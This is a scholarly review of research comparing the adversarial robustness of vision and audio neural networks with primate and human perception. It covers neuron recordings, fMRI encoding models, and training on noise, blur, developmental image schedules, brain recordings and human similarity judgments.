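Nobody can compute the gradient of a biological neuron, so Guo and colleagues computed image perturbations on a model of the neurons instead. They fitted a robust ResNet-50 to responses recorded at 21 sites in a macaque's brain, used it to perturb images, recorded the neurons' responses to those images, and retrained the model on them. They repeated this cycle over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations on the neurons grew by a factor of 2.7.

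The units just before the output of a standard ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the IT sites, while those of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The measured sensitivity of the neurons is a lower limit, because the attack on them used an imperfect model, whereas the attack on the networks used their exact gradients. A better attack on the neurons could only widen the gap between the IT sites and the robust units.

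Even perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 1 had an effect, which is smaller than changing a single pixel from black to white (√3, or about 1.73). The researchers also took photographs from the category that a site responded to least, such as dogs, and perturbed them to raise its response. At an average size of about 4, the response exceeded the site's response to the category it responded to most. At a size of 10, the sites averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the categories they responded to most. The perturbed images usually did not look like those categories.

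This complicates the argument that robust networks should resemble people because people ignore small changes. A person can still see a dog while individual neurons respond as if to something else. Later stages of the brain may combine the responses of many neurons, so that their changes cancel out. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. In either case, perception would not need individual neurons to be stable, and a network whose units are as stable as IT sites might still be easier to fool than a person.

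### Hearing

Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared two networks of the same design that recognise spoken words against background sounds. One had standard training and the other adversarial training on the cochleagram. The researchers fitted both to fMRI responses that earlier studies had collected from 30 people listening to natural sounds.

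The two encoding models predicted responses to new natural sounds about equally well. They also predicted almost the same responses as each other, which makes a tie inevitable, since no recording can favour one of two identical predictions. Skrill and colleagues therefore synthesised a set of sounds to pull the predictions apart. They adjusted the sounds to minimise

Σ over voxels of { cov( r̂_S, r̂_R )² + ½ [ var(r̂_S) − V ]² + ½ [ var(r̂_R) − V ]² }

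where r̂_S and r̂_R are the predictions of the standard and robust models, and V is five times the variance that natural sounds produce. The covariance term makes the two sets of predictions unrelated. Sounds that all produced the same response would satisfy it trivially, so the other terms require both models to predict large differences between the sounds. Large differences are also easier to detect above the noise of the scanner.

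Some of the resulting sounds resembled speech, and others were wavering tones or dense noise. The researchers played them, along with natural sounds, to six new participants in a scanner. On natural sounds, the models were again equally accurate. On the synthetic sounds, the standard model's accuracy fell to nearly zero, while the robust model's was slightly higher than on natural sounds. The difference appeared in almost every voxel of the auditory cortex.

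The search had equal power over both models, but a standard network is much easier to manipulate. Its predictions probably varied because of features that the brain does not respond to and that a search can change almost freely. The experiment shows that the standard network contains such features and that the robust one relies on them far less. It does not show that these features matter for ordinary sounds, on which the two models did equally well. It also compares only one pair of networks. However, Reznik and colleagues cite 2026 papers by this team and by the macaque researchers as further evidence that adversarial training makes networks correspond more closely to biological perception.

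### Fragile models of human visual cortex

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) built encoding models of human vision from 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They used existing fMRI responses from four people to 1,000 photographs, in three regions that respond most to faces, bodies and scenes respectively. They then searched for small perturbations that would change the predicted responses most.

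The standard models had similar accuracy, but even perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 1 strongly shifted the predictions of all of them, while random noise of the same size had little effect. The robust models' predictions shifted much less. A perturbation that disrupted one standard model usually had little effect on the others. Perturbations from robust models transferred better, especially to other robust models, though this may be partly because the robust networks all had the same design.

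From these measurements of models, McNeal and Ratan Murty argue that robust models are closer to the brain, partly on the premise that a change people cannot see should not alter a brain response much. Their pilot data suggested that people could not detect perturbations of size 5, but they did not scan anyone looking at the perturbed images. The recordings by Guo and colleagues give some reason to doubt the premise, since perturbations smaller than 5 had large effects on macaque IT sites. The premise could still be true of fMRI, because a voxel pools many neurons and their changes may cancel out.

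Larger perturbations from the robust models changed what the photographs showed. Perturbations targeting the face region made an image look more or less like a face. Those designed to raise the scene region's predicted response turned people into parts of the background. McNeal and Ratan Murty present these images as predictions for future experiments, so the images are not yet evidence that the brain regions would respond as the models do.

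An earlier abstract by the same researchers, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models of human fMRI responses* (2024), reports that adversarial training made encoding models more robust but less accurate at predicting brain responses. Sparse maps, which give most features a weight of zero, also tended to be more robust. The near-ties that Prince, Skrill and their colleagues found suggest that any loss of accuracy is often small.

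### Decision variable correlation

The results on control favour robust networks, but a comparison of how networks and brains separate categories does not. Qian and colleagues call their measure decision variable correlation. For two classes, such as cars and planes, they calculate it as follows:

1. They take each observer's internal responses to the images. For a macaque, these are the firing rates of its neurons, and for a network, the activations in the layer before the class scores. They reduce both to 25 dimensions.
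2. For each observer, they find the axis that best separates cars from planes.
3. Each image's position along that axis is its decision variable, which indicates how car-like or plane-like it is to that observer.
4. They correlate the two observers' decision variables across the images of a single class, then average over both classes and all pairs of classes.

The restriction to a single class is important because any two observers who can tell cars from planes would agree to some extent across both classes. Among cars alone, agreement means that the cars that seem most plane-like to one observer also seem most plane-like to the other.

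Noise in the recordings would lower the correlation, so Qian and colleagues correct for it. They split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and compute

ρ = r_cross / √( r_A · r_B )

Here r_cross is the geometric mean of the correlations between half of observer A's data and half of observer B's, r_A is the correlation between the two halves of A's data, and r_B is the same for B. If r_cross is 0.3, r_A is 0.6 and r_B is 0.9, the corrected value is about 0.41.

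The recordings came from 100 V4 and IT neurons in each of two macaques as they viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight classes.

| Observers compared | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two macaques | 0.57 |
| Standard networks and macaques | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks and macaques | 0.27 |
| Networks trained on larger collections and macaques | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

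The difference between 0.29 and 0.27 is smaller than the variation among the standard networks, so adversarial training brought no improvement but did no clear harm. The robust networks' lower accuracy is unlikely to have hidden a benefit. Among the 43 standard networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the macaques (a correlation of −0.70), so lower accuracy should, if anything, have made the robust networks more similar.

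The nine robust networks resembled one another closely despite their different designs. Robust training therefore seems to lead networks to separate these classes in a shared way that differs from the macaques'. Reznik and colleagues found much less agreement among the robust networks they tested, but their images were chosen because robust networks disagreed about them.

The result also differs from the slight gain in error consistency with people. Part of the reason may be that decision variable correlation, unlike kappa, does not depend on observers' accuracy or bias towards particular answers. The studies also used different species and images. Qian and colleagues caution that they recorded few neurons from few animals, and that objects such as chairs and tables may mean less to macaques than to people.

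### Whether control and category decisions can come apart

A network could steer neurons well and still separate categories differently from the brain. Prince and colleagues calculated a correlation within each starting photograph's series of altered versions, then averaged across photographs. Suppose a site responds to three photographs with 10, 20 and 30 spikes per second, a model predicts 30, 10 and 20, and both the responses and the predictions rise by 5 with each step of alteration. The correlation within every series would be perfect, even though the model ranks the photographs wrongly. Decision variable correlation, by contrast, depends on how an observer ranks separate images and includes no altered versions of the same image.

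That cannot be the whole explanation, since the encoding models in the macaque experiments also predicted responses across different photographs. The fitting step probably matters more. An encoding model reweights a network's features to suit each recording site, whereas Qian and colleagues fit nothing to the brain data and use whichever axis best separates the classes within the network's own strongest dimensions. A robust network may therefore contain features that closely match a neuron but rely mainly on other features to tell a car from a plane.

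The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to this distinction. Prince and colleagues recorded from face-selective parts of IT and tested one robust ResNet-50. Qian and colleagues combined recordings from V4 and IT, used eight object classes, and took their robust networks from RobustBench, whose ImageNet leaderboard uses an ℓ∞ bound.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running both tests on the same neurons with the same standard and robust networks. They could also calculate decision variable correlation twice, once from each network's own features and once from the responses its encoding models predict for the recorded sites. If the robust network matched the macaque only in the second calculation, it would have the right features but weigh them differently when separating categories. If it matched in neither, it would be able to control neurons only with images close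 to the starting photographs.

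## Training on noise, blur or human data instead

People learn to see without facing adversarial attacks, but they often encounter rain, fog, blur and poor light. Some researchers think this experience makes human vision robust, so they train networks on degraded images and compare the results with people. Others train networks on brain recordings or human judgments, then test whether the networks have become more robust.

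### Recognising objects in noise

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, mixed black-and-white photographs with noise in varying proportions:

T = w · S + (1 − w) · N

S is the photograph, N is the noise and w is the photograph's share of the mixture. The researchers used two kinds of noise. Pixel noise gives every pixel a separate random value, like television static. Cloud-like noise has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural photographs but contains no objects.

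Twenty people saw 800 mixtures of each kind for 200 milliseconds each and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers gave the same test to eight standard ImageNet networks. They then found the threshold value of w at which each observer reached 50% accuracy. A lower threshold means the observer tolerates more noise.

| Observers | Threshold in pixel noise | Threshold in cloud-like noise |
|---|---|---|
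| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Standard networks | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People tolerated far more noise than the networks did. Pixel noise was easier than cloud-like noise for people but harder for seven of the eight networks. It should be easier, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels much of it and leaves the larger shapes intact. Standard networks apparently do not learn to do this averaging.

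The researchers then trained a network called VGG-19 on both kinds of noise, at values of w from 0.2 to 0.99, and on clean photographs. The clean photographs mattered because training at a single noise level made the network worse at recognising ordinary pictures. The resulting network tolerated more noise than any of the 20 people and, like them, did better with pixel noise than with the other kind.

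A network can outperform people without resembling them, so Jang and colleagues also tested whether people and the network found the same pictures difficult. Another 20 people watched each photograph emerge slowly from pixel noise and pressed a key when they could name the object. The noise-trained network's thresholds correlated with theirs at 0.53 (28% of variance shared), compared with 0.24 (6%) for a VGG-19 given the same amount of extra training on clean pictures. Two random halves of the human group correlated at 0.94 (88%), so noise training closed only part of the gap.

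Eight people also viewed 16 photographs in an fMRI scanner, each shown clean and in each of the two kinds of noise. For every pair of these 48 images, the researchers calculated how similar the brain's responses to the two images were, and did the same for each layer of the networks. They then compared the brain's similarities with each layer's. This method, called representational similarity analysis, doesn't require fitting a map between network units and voxels. From the fourth layer onwards, the noise-trained network matched the brain better than the standard one did, in both early and late visual areas.

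The scanner test favoured the noise-trained network because two-thirds of the images were noisy, and a network that cannot detect an object is unlikely to respond to it as the brain does. At the noise level used in the scanner (w = 0.4), standard networks typically recognised fewer than half of the objects, while people were at least 95% accurate at judging whether a picture showed something living.

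### Learning to see through noise

Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, asked what people learn when they practise on noisy pictures. In their first experiment, 20 people practised on 800 pictures over four sessions and could then recognise new pictures in heavier noise.

In the second experiment, 16 people practised only on animals and another 16 only on objects such as teapots and jeeps. Everyone in the animal group improved on new pictures of animals, but the group did not improve on objects. In the object group, 13 of the 16 people improved on new objects and the group did not improve on animals, although the difference between its gains on objects and animals was not significant (p = 0.099). People seem to have learned how particular kinds of things look in noise, since learning to filter out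 the noise should have helped them with both animals and objects.

Six standard networks trained on the same pictures improved on both groups of categories, though more on the group they had trained on. The researchers then repeated the experiment with networks that had first trained on mild noise until they were about as accurate as people were before practice. These networks improved only on the categories they later trained on, as people did.

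Training only the first four of VGG-19's 19 layers produced mostly general gains, while training only the last seven produced gains mostly specific to the trained categories. Jang and Tong infer that the early stages of human vision were already well adapted to noise before the experiment, so practice refined the later stages.

The experiment shows that a few hours of practice can make adult vision more robust. It is weaker evidence that people acquired their initial robustness in the same way, because the networks matched people only after the researchers chose a suitable starting point. People could have had the same starting point because they inherited a visual system that already copes well with noise. Jang and colleagues note that children become much better at recognising objects in pixel noise between the ages of 3 and 5, but this could reflect either learning or physical maturation.

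### Training on blurred pictures

Blur is more common than noise in everyday vision. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, and objects much nearer or farther than the one in focus look blurred. Image datasets such as ImageNet, by contrast, consist mostly of sharp photographs.

Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur in convolutional neural networks*, trained eight network designs in three ways:

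- Standard training used only sharp pictures.
- Weak-blur training used 69.4% sharp pictures and blurred the rest by amounts estimated from recordings of people's gaze during everyday tasks, such as making a sandwich.
- Strong-blur training used sharp pictures and four levels of blur in equal shares, to imitate the loss of resolution away from the centre of gaze. The heaviest blur had a standard deviation of 8 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide.

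The strong-blur networks chose shape over texture more than 60% of the time on the cue-conflict images. Blur training improved accuracy on 14 of 19 types of image corruption, including several kinds of random noise that the networks had never trained on. Strong blur did not help with fog, snow or low contrast. The blur-trained networks made errors more like people's on the 17 sets of altered images that Geirhos and colleagues collected. They also predicted responses to sharp pictures in macaque V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex, better than standard networks did, but not in V4 or IT.

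Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida obtained less encouraging results on shape in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023). Training on a mix of sharp and blurred images gave their networks a human-like tolerance of blur but improved their recognition of overall shape only slightly or not at all. They found no sign that the networks integrated coarse and fine information internally as human visual cortex does.

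The two results can both be right. Jang and Tong's strong-blur networks responded most to low spatial frequencies, and this tendency can raise shape bias even if a network has not learned how an object's parts fit together.

In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) compared training on several kinds of degraded images. They measured how much blur or noise people could tolerate in 800 pictures, with 20 people for each, and trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on images with blur, random noise or simulated snow, fog and rain. Blur training gave the broadest tolerance, covering both blur and noise. Noise training gave tolerance thresholds that correlated best with people's. Weather training improved robustness least, but every kind of degraded image gave thresholds closer to people's than standard training did.

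### The ecological vision hypothesis

Tong and Jang (2026), in *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, propose that people learn robust vision from frequent exposure to difficult viewing conditions. If so, networks trained under similar conditions should become more robust and more like people. Tong and Jang give blur a special role because it is so common and may encourage the visual system to rely more on overall shape than on local texture.

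The experiments with noise and blur support the prediction about networks, but the weather results complicate it. People encounter snow, fog and rain in daily life, yet training on artificial static produced more human-like networks than training on weather did. Parde and colleagues attribute this to how severely the images were degraded, because networks trained on milder artificial noise did about as poorly as those trained on weather. The strength of the degradation may therefore matter more than its resemblance to everyday conditions.

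The hypothesis also concerns a different kind of robustness from the one adversarial training provides. Rain and blur do not depend on the observer's weaknesses, whereas an adversary computes each change to exploit them. Nobody experiences changes designed for their own visual system, so everyday experience could explain human resistance to them only indirectly, through the features it leads people to use.

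Jang and Tong tested this indirect route by attacking their blur-trained networks with PGD.

| Training | Accuracy under attack, ℓ∞ bound of 0.001 | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 bound of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.61% | 4.47% |
| Strong blur | 19.63% | 12.04% |

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ bound is about a quarter of a level, or one-sixteenth of the usual ImageNet bound of 4 levels. Training on strong blur helped measurably, but the networks still misclassified about four-fifths of the pictures. The adversarially trained ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues used kept 42.2% accuracy at the 4-level bound, under a stronger set of attacks.

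The small gain fits the finding by Shao and colleagues that a preference for low frequencies adds little robustness to attacks. Training on noise also gives little protection against attacks, and in the metamer experiments, training on random changes brought no benefit comparable to adversarial training's. Training on degraded images can therefore make networks handle poor pictures more like humans do, while leaving them far more vulnerable to attacks than adversarially trained networks.

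### A developmental visual diet

Newborns have very blurry vision. Their acuity is below 20/600, according to *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), which means they must be within 20 feet of something to see the detail that an adult with normal sight sees from 600 feet. Acuity rises towards the adult 20/20 over the first few years.

*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) bases its training schedule on measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. The pictures change in three ways as training progresses.

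**Acuity.** The program blurs each picture with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation, in pixels, is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · W / (100 · a)

where W is the picture's width and a is the acuity at the current age. For a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 at 20/600 and 0.3 at 20/20.

**Contrast sensitivity.** The program splits the picture into its spatial frequencies and deletes every component whose power is below a threshold:

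threshold = P · β · (1 − C) / max(⌊t/λ⌋, 1)

P is the power of the strongest component, t is the age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants β and λ set how high the threshold starts and how fast it falls. Faint patterns are missing early in training and return as the threshold drops.

**Colour.** The program mixes a grey version of the picture with the colour version. The share of colour rises from 0 at birth to 1 in adulthood.

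The researchers always tested the networks on sharp, full-colour pictures. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 1.5 million photographs, using three settings of the schedule that favoured accuracy, shape bias or a balance of the two. The standard network had 62.99% accuracy and a shape bias of 34%. The setting that favoured accuracy gave 65.03% accuracy and a shape bias of 70%, so the diet can increase shape bias without reducing accuracy. The balanced setting raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The setting that favoured shape gave a shape bias of 90%, close to the adult human average of about 96%.

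To find out which change mattered most, Lu and colleagues trained networks with only some of them. Contrast sensitivity alone gave a shape bias of 73%, acuity alone gave 41%, and all three together gave 85%. They conclude that contrast sensitivity contributes most, because strong low-frequency patterns carry an object's overall structure while weak ones mostly carry texture.

The comparison does not fully separate contrast from blur. Fine detail is faint in most photographs, so deleting faint components also removes much of the fine detail. Contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so a network on the contrast schedule is trained on degraded pictures for longer.

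The order of the pictures also mattered. When the researchers trained the network on the same mixture of degraded pictures but shuffled the ages, shape bias was lower than with the chronological schedule. Yoshihara and colleagues found little benefit in moving from blurred to sharp pictures, but they varied only blur.

A high score on cue-conflict images can come from a preference for coarse outlines, so Lu and colleagues added a test in which the parts of a scene form a hidden shape, such as a cat. A network trained on ImageNet with the shape-favouring diet identified 36.21% of the shapes, compared with 8.71% for a standard ResNet-50 and 14.32% for one trained on repainted photographs. The diet therefore did more than teach the network to ignore painted textures. But hidden shapes may also be easier to find when fine detail is missing, so the test does not completely rule out a preference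 for coarse outlines as the explanation.

On badly corrupted pictures, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the standard one when the corruption was noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate when it was a loss of image quality such as pixelation. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) reports that similar training data also makes networks trained without labels more robust to corruptions.

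Lu and colleagues also report better resistance to attacks, with accuracy rising from 11% to 39% under PGD and from 17% to 40% under the fast gradient sign method. The strongest of these attacks had an ℓ∞ bound of 0.001, about a quarter of a pixel level, which is the same bound that Jang and Tong used. The attacks that the paper calls "black-box" add random noise without searching for a damaging change.

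For comparison, the researchers trained networks with PGD at bounds of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks did well against gradient-based attacks. The balanced network did better under random noise, with about twice their accuracy when noise turned scattered pixels black or white. It also matched or beat them on most everyday corruptions apart from JPEG compression, had a higher shape bias, and trained in less than a quarter of the time.

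The diet is therefore a strong alternative to adversarial training for robustness to everyday image degradation and for shape bias. It is unknown whether it gives useful protection at the usual perturbation bounds, because the attacks on it were much weaker. Testing it with AutoAttack at 4/255 would settle this and also check for masked gradients.

### Training networks to match brain recordings

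If human-like processing causes robustness, making a network more brain-like should make it more robust. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*. They used CORnet-S, a network whose stages correspond to regions of the ventral stream, and trained its late stages to respond more like macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

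The network then matched IT better, even for animals and pictures left out of training. It also agreed more closely with human behaviour on several benchmarks and became more robust to attacks. Because Dapello and colleagues changed the match to IT directly, their result is better evidence that the match causes these gains than a correlation between networks would be. It also fits Shao and colleagues' finding that networks gained more robustness from being matched to later brain regions than to earlier ones.

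An additional training target can make a network more robust without teaching it anything about the brain. *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026) notes that earlier experiments with V1 found similar benefits when random numbers with similar statistics replaced the recordings. The researchers therefore fitted a small network, CORnet-Z, to macaque recordings from V1, V4 and IT and tested it on 19 types of corruption, repeating each experiment from ten random starts.

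The benefits were modest. With one common method of matching the network to the brain, fitting helped only when it used IT alone, and only on pixelated and JPEG-compressed pictures. When the network was fitted to all three areas together, the best of three matching methods improved accuracy on 4 of the 19 corruptions. Randomising the recordings had a mild effect on that method and no effect on another, so some of the benefit does not depend on the brain's responses to particular pictures. The network's accuracy on clean pictures was only about 45%, and larger networks might learn more from the same recordings.

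Fitting to IT may also have limits. Guo and colleagues found that individual IT sites were at least as sensitive to small adversarial changes as the units of adversarially trained networks. A perfect copy of those sites would therefore not have steadier units than existing robust networks, but it could still give steadier answers if it also copied how the brain combines the sites' responses.

Networks can also become more brain-like without being trained on brain recordings. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) describes a model that predicts V2 responses unusually well. A deeper network that used this model as its first part recognised unusual images better and behaved more like people. Unlike adversarial training, this did not reduce the network's accuracy at recognising objects.

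### Training on human judgments

Human judgments are easier to collect than brain recordings. Harmonization trains networks on maps of the parts of a picture that people find informative, and it increased the size of the changes needed to fool the networks. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) instead used similarity judgments, in which people saw three pictures and chose the odd one out.

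There were too few of these judgments to retrain a large network directly, so the researchers created more with a method called AligNet:

1. They adjusted the representations of one large network, the teacher, until its choices resembled people's. It agreed with people on 61.7% of trials, where guessing would score 33.3% and the noise ceiling was 66.67%.
2. They used the teacher to judge many new sets of three ImageNet pictures.
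3. They trained other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgments, including how certain it was about each one.

The biggest improvement was in broad distinctions. Before this training, one standard classifier represented lizards much like some plants and fruits, probably because of their similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it grouped lizards with other animals. On new trials with pictures from very different categories, its agreement with people's majority choice rose from 36.09% to 65.70%. Individual people agreed with one another 61.92% of the time. A network can exceed that figure because a majority choice is more consistent than one person's.

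AligNet training also raised accuracy on the ImageNet-A test by up to 9.5 points. The "A" stands for "adversarial", but the test consists of unaltered natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong. The networks also improved on tests in which the examples of a category differed from those in training. These results show that human judgments can help networks recognise difficult or unfamiliar pictures, but they don't measure resistance to adversarial attacks.

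Similarity judgments alone may not provide such resistance, because they compare whole pictures that differ greatly and so do little to constrain how a network responds to tiny changes. The standard DINO network that Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues tested agreed with people on most similarity trials, but on almost none under attack.

### Correlations across many networks

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, by Hoak, Li and McDaniel, compares existing networks instead of training new ones. Brain-Score had results for 434 networks, of which the researchers could obtain 240 and test 144. They compared each network's scores on 105 benchmarks with its accuracy under AutoAttack at bounds of a quarter, a half and one level.

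Average scores predicted robustness poorly. Average agreement with human behaviour explained 6% of the variance in robust accuracy at the smallest bound and almost none at one level. Average performance on recognition tasks, many of them with altered images, explained 19% and 2%, respectively. The neural scores were also weak predictors.

Some individual benchmarks correlated positively with robustness. Networks that chose shape over texture tended to be more robust at one level. Networks that, like people, recognised distorted silhouettes poorly also tended to be more robust at the smallest bound. Standard networks often recognise such silhouettes better than people do, which suggests that these networks rely less than people do on an object's overall arrangement. But many behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robust accuracy at the larger bounds, so averaging the benchmarks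 hides opposite trends.

The researchers excluded seven networks with a first stage modelled on V1 because their gradients were altered or masked, and suggest that earlier reports may have overestimated such networks' robustness. The VOneAlexNet in the metamer experiments belongs to the same family. If its robustness was overestimated, its comparison with LowpassAlexNet is weaker evidence that robustness and human-like invariances can vary independently.

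When the researchers grouped networks by their benchmark scores, the robust ones formed a tight cluster while the others were scattered. They conclude that particular kinds of alignment lead to robustness and that designers could train networks to have them. But the same pattern would appear if one training method caused both the alignment and the robustness. Suppose a collection contains 130 standard networks and 14 adversarially trained ones, and adversarial training raises both shape bias and robust accuracy. Shape bias will then predict robustness across the collection, even if raising shape bias some other way would not make a network more robust.

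Researchers can try to adjust for such differences, but networks rarely differ in only one way. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) reports that training method and training set size were so closely related in its sample that their effects were hard to separate. An apparent advantage of vision transformers over convolutional networks disappeared when the researchers compared only recent designs.

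Some of these correlations could also arise by chance. The 105 benchmarks and three bounds give 315 correlations, and about 16 of them would be significant at the usual 5% level even if no benchmark were related to robustness.

A weak correlation does not rule out a causal effect. Training a network to match the inferior temporal (IT) cortex might make it more robust even if existing networks' IT scores hardly predict robustness, because those networks differ in many other ways that affect robustness. Correlations are most useful for choosing which experiments to run, and the results can contradict what the correlations suggested, as they did when Shao and colleagues trained networks to rely on the human frequency band.

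A convincing experiment would give several copies of one network the same pictures and the same amount of training. One group of copies would also train on human or brain data, and a control group would train on the same data with the responses shuffled between pictures. If only the first group became more robust under AutoAttack at the usual bounds, the information in the human or brain data would be the likely cause.
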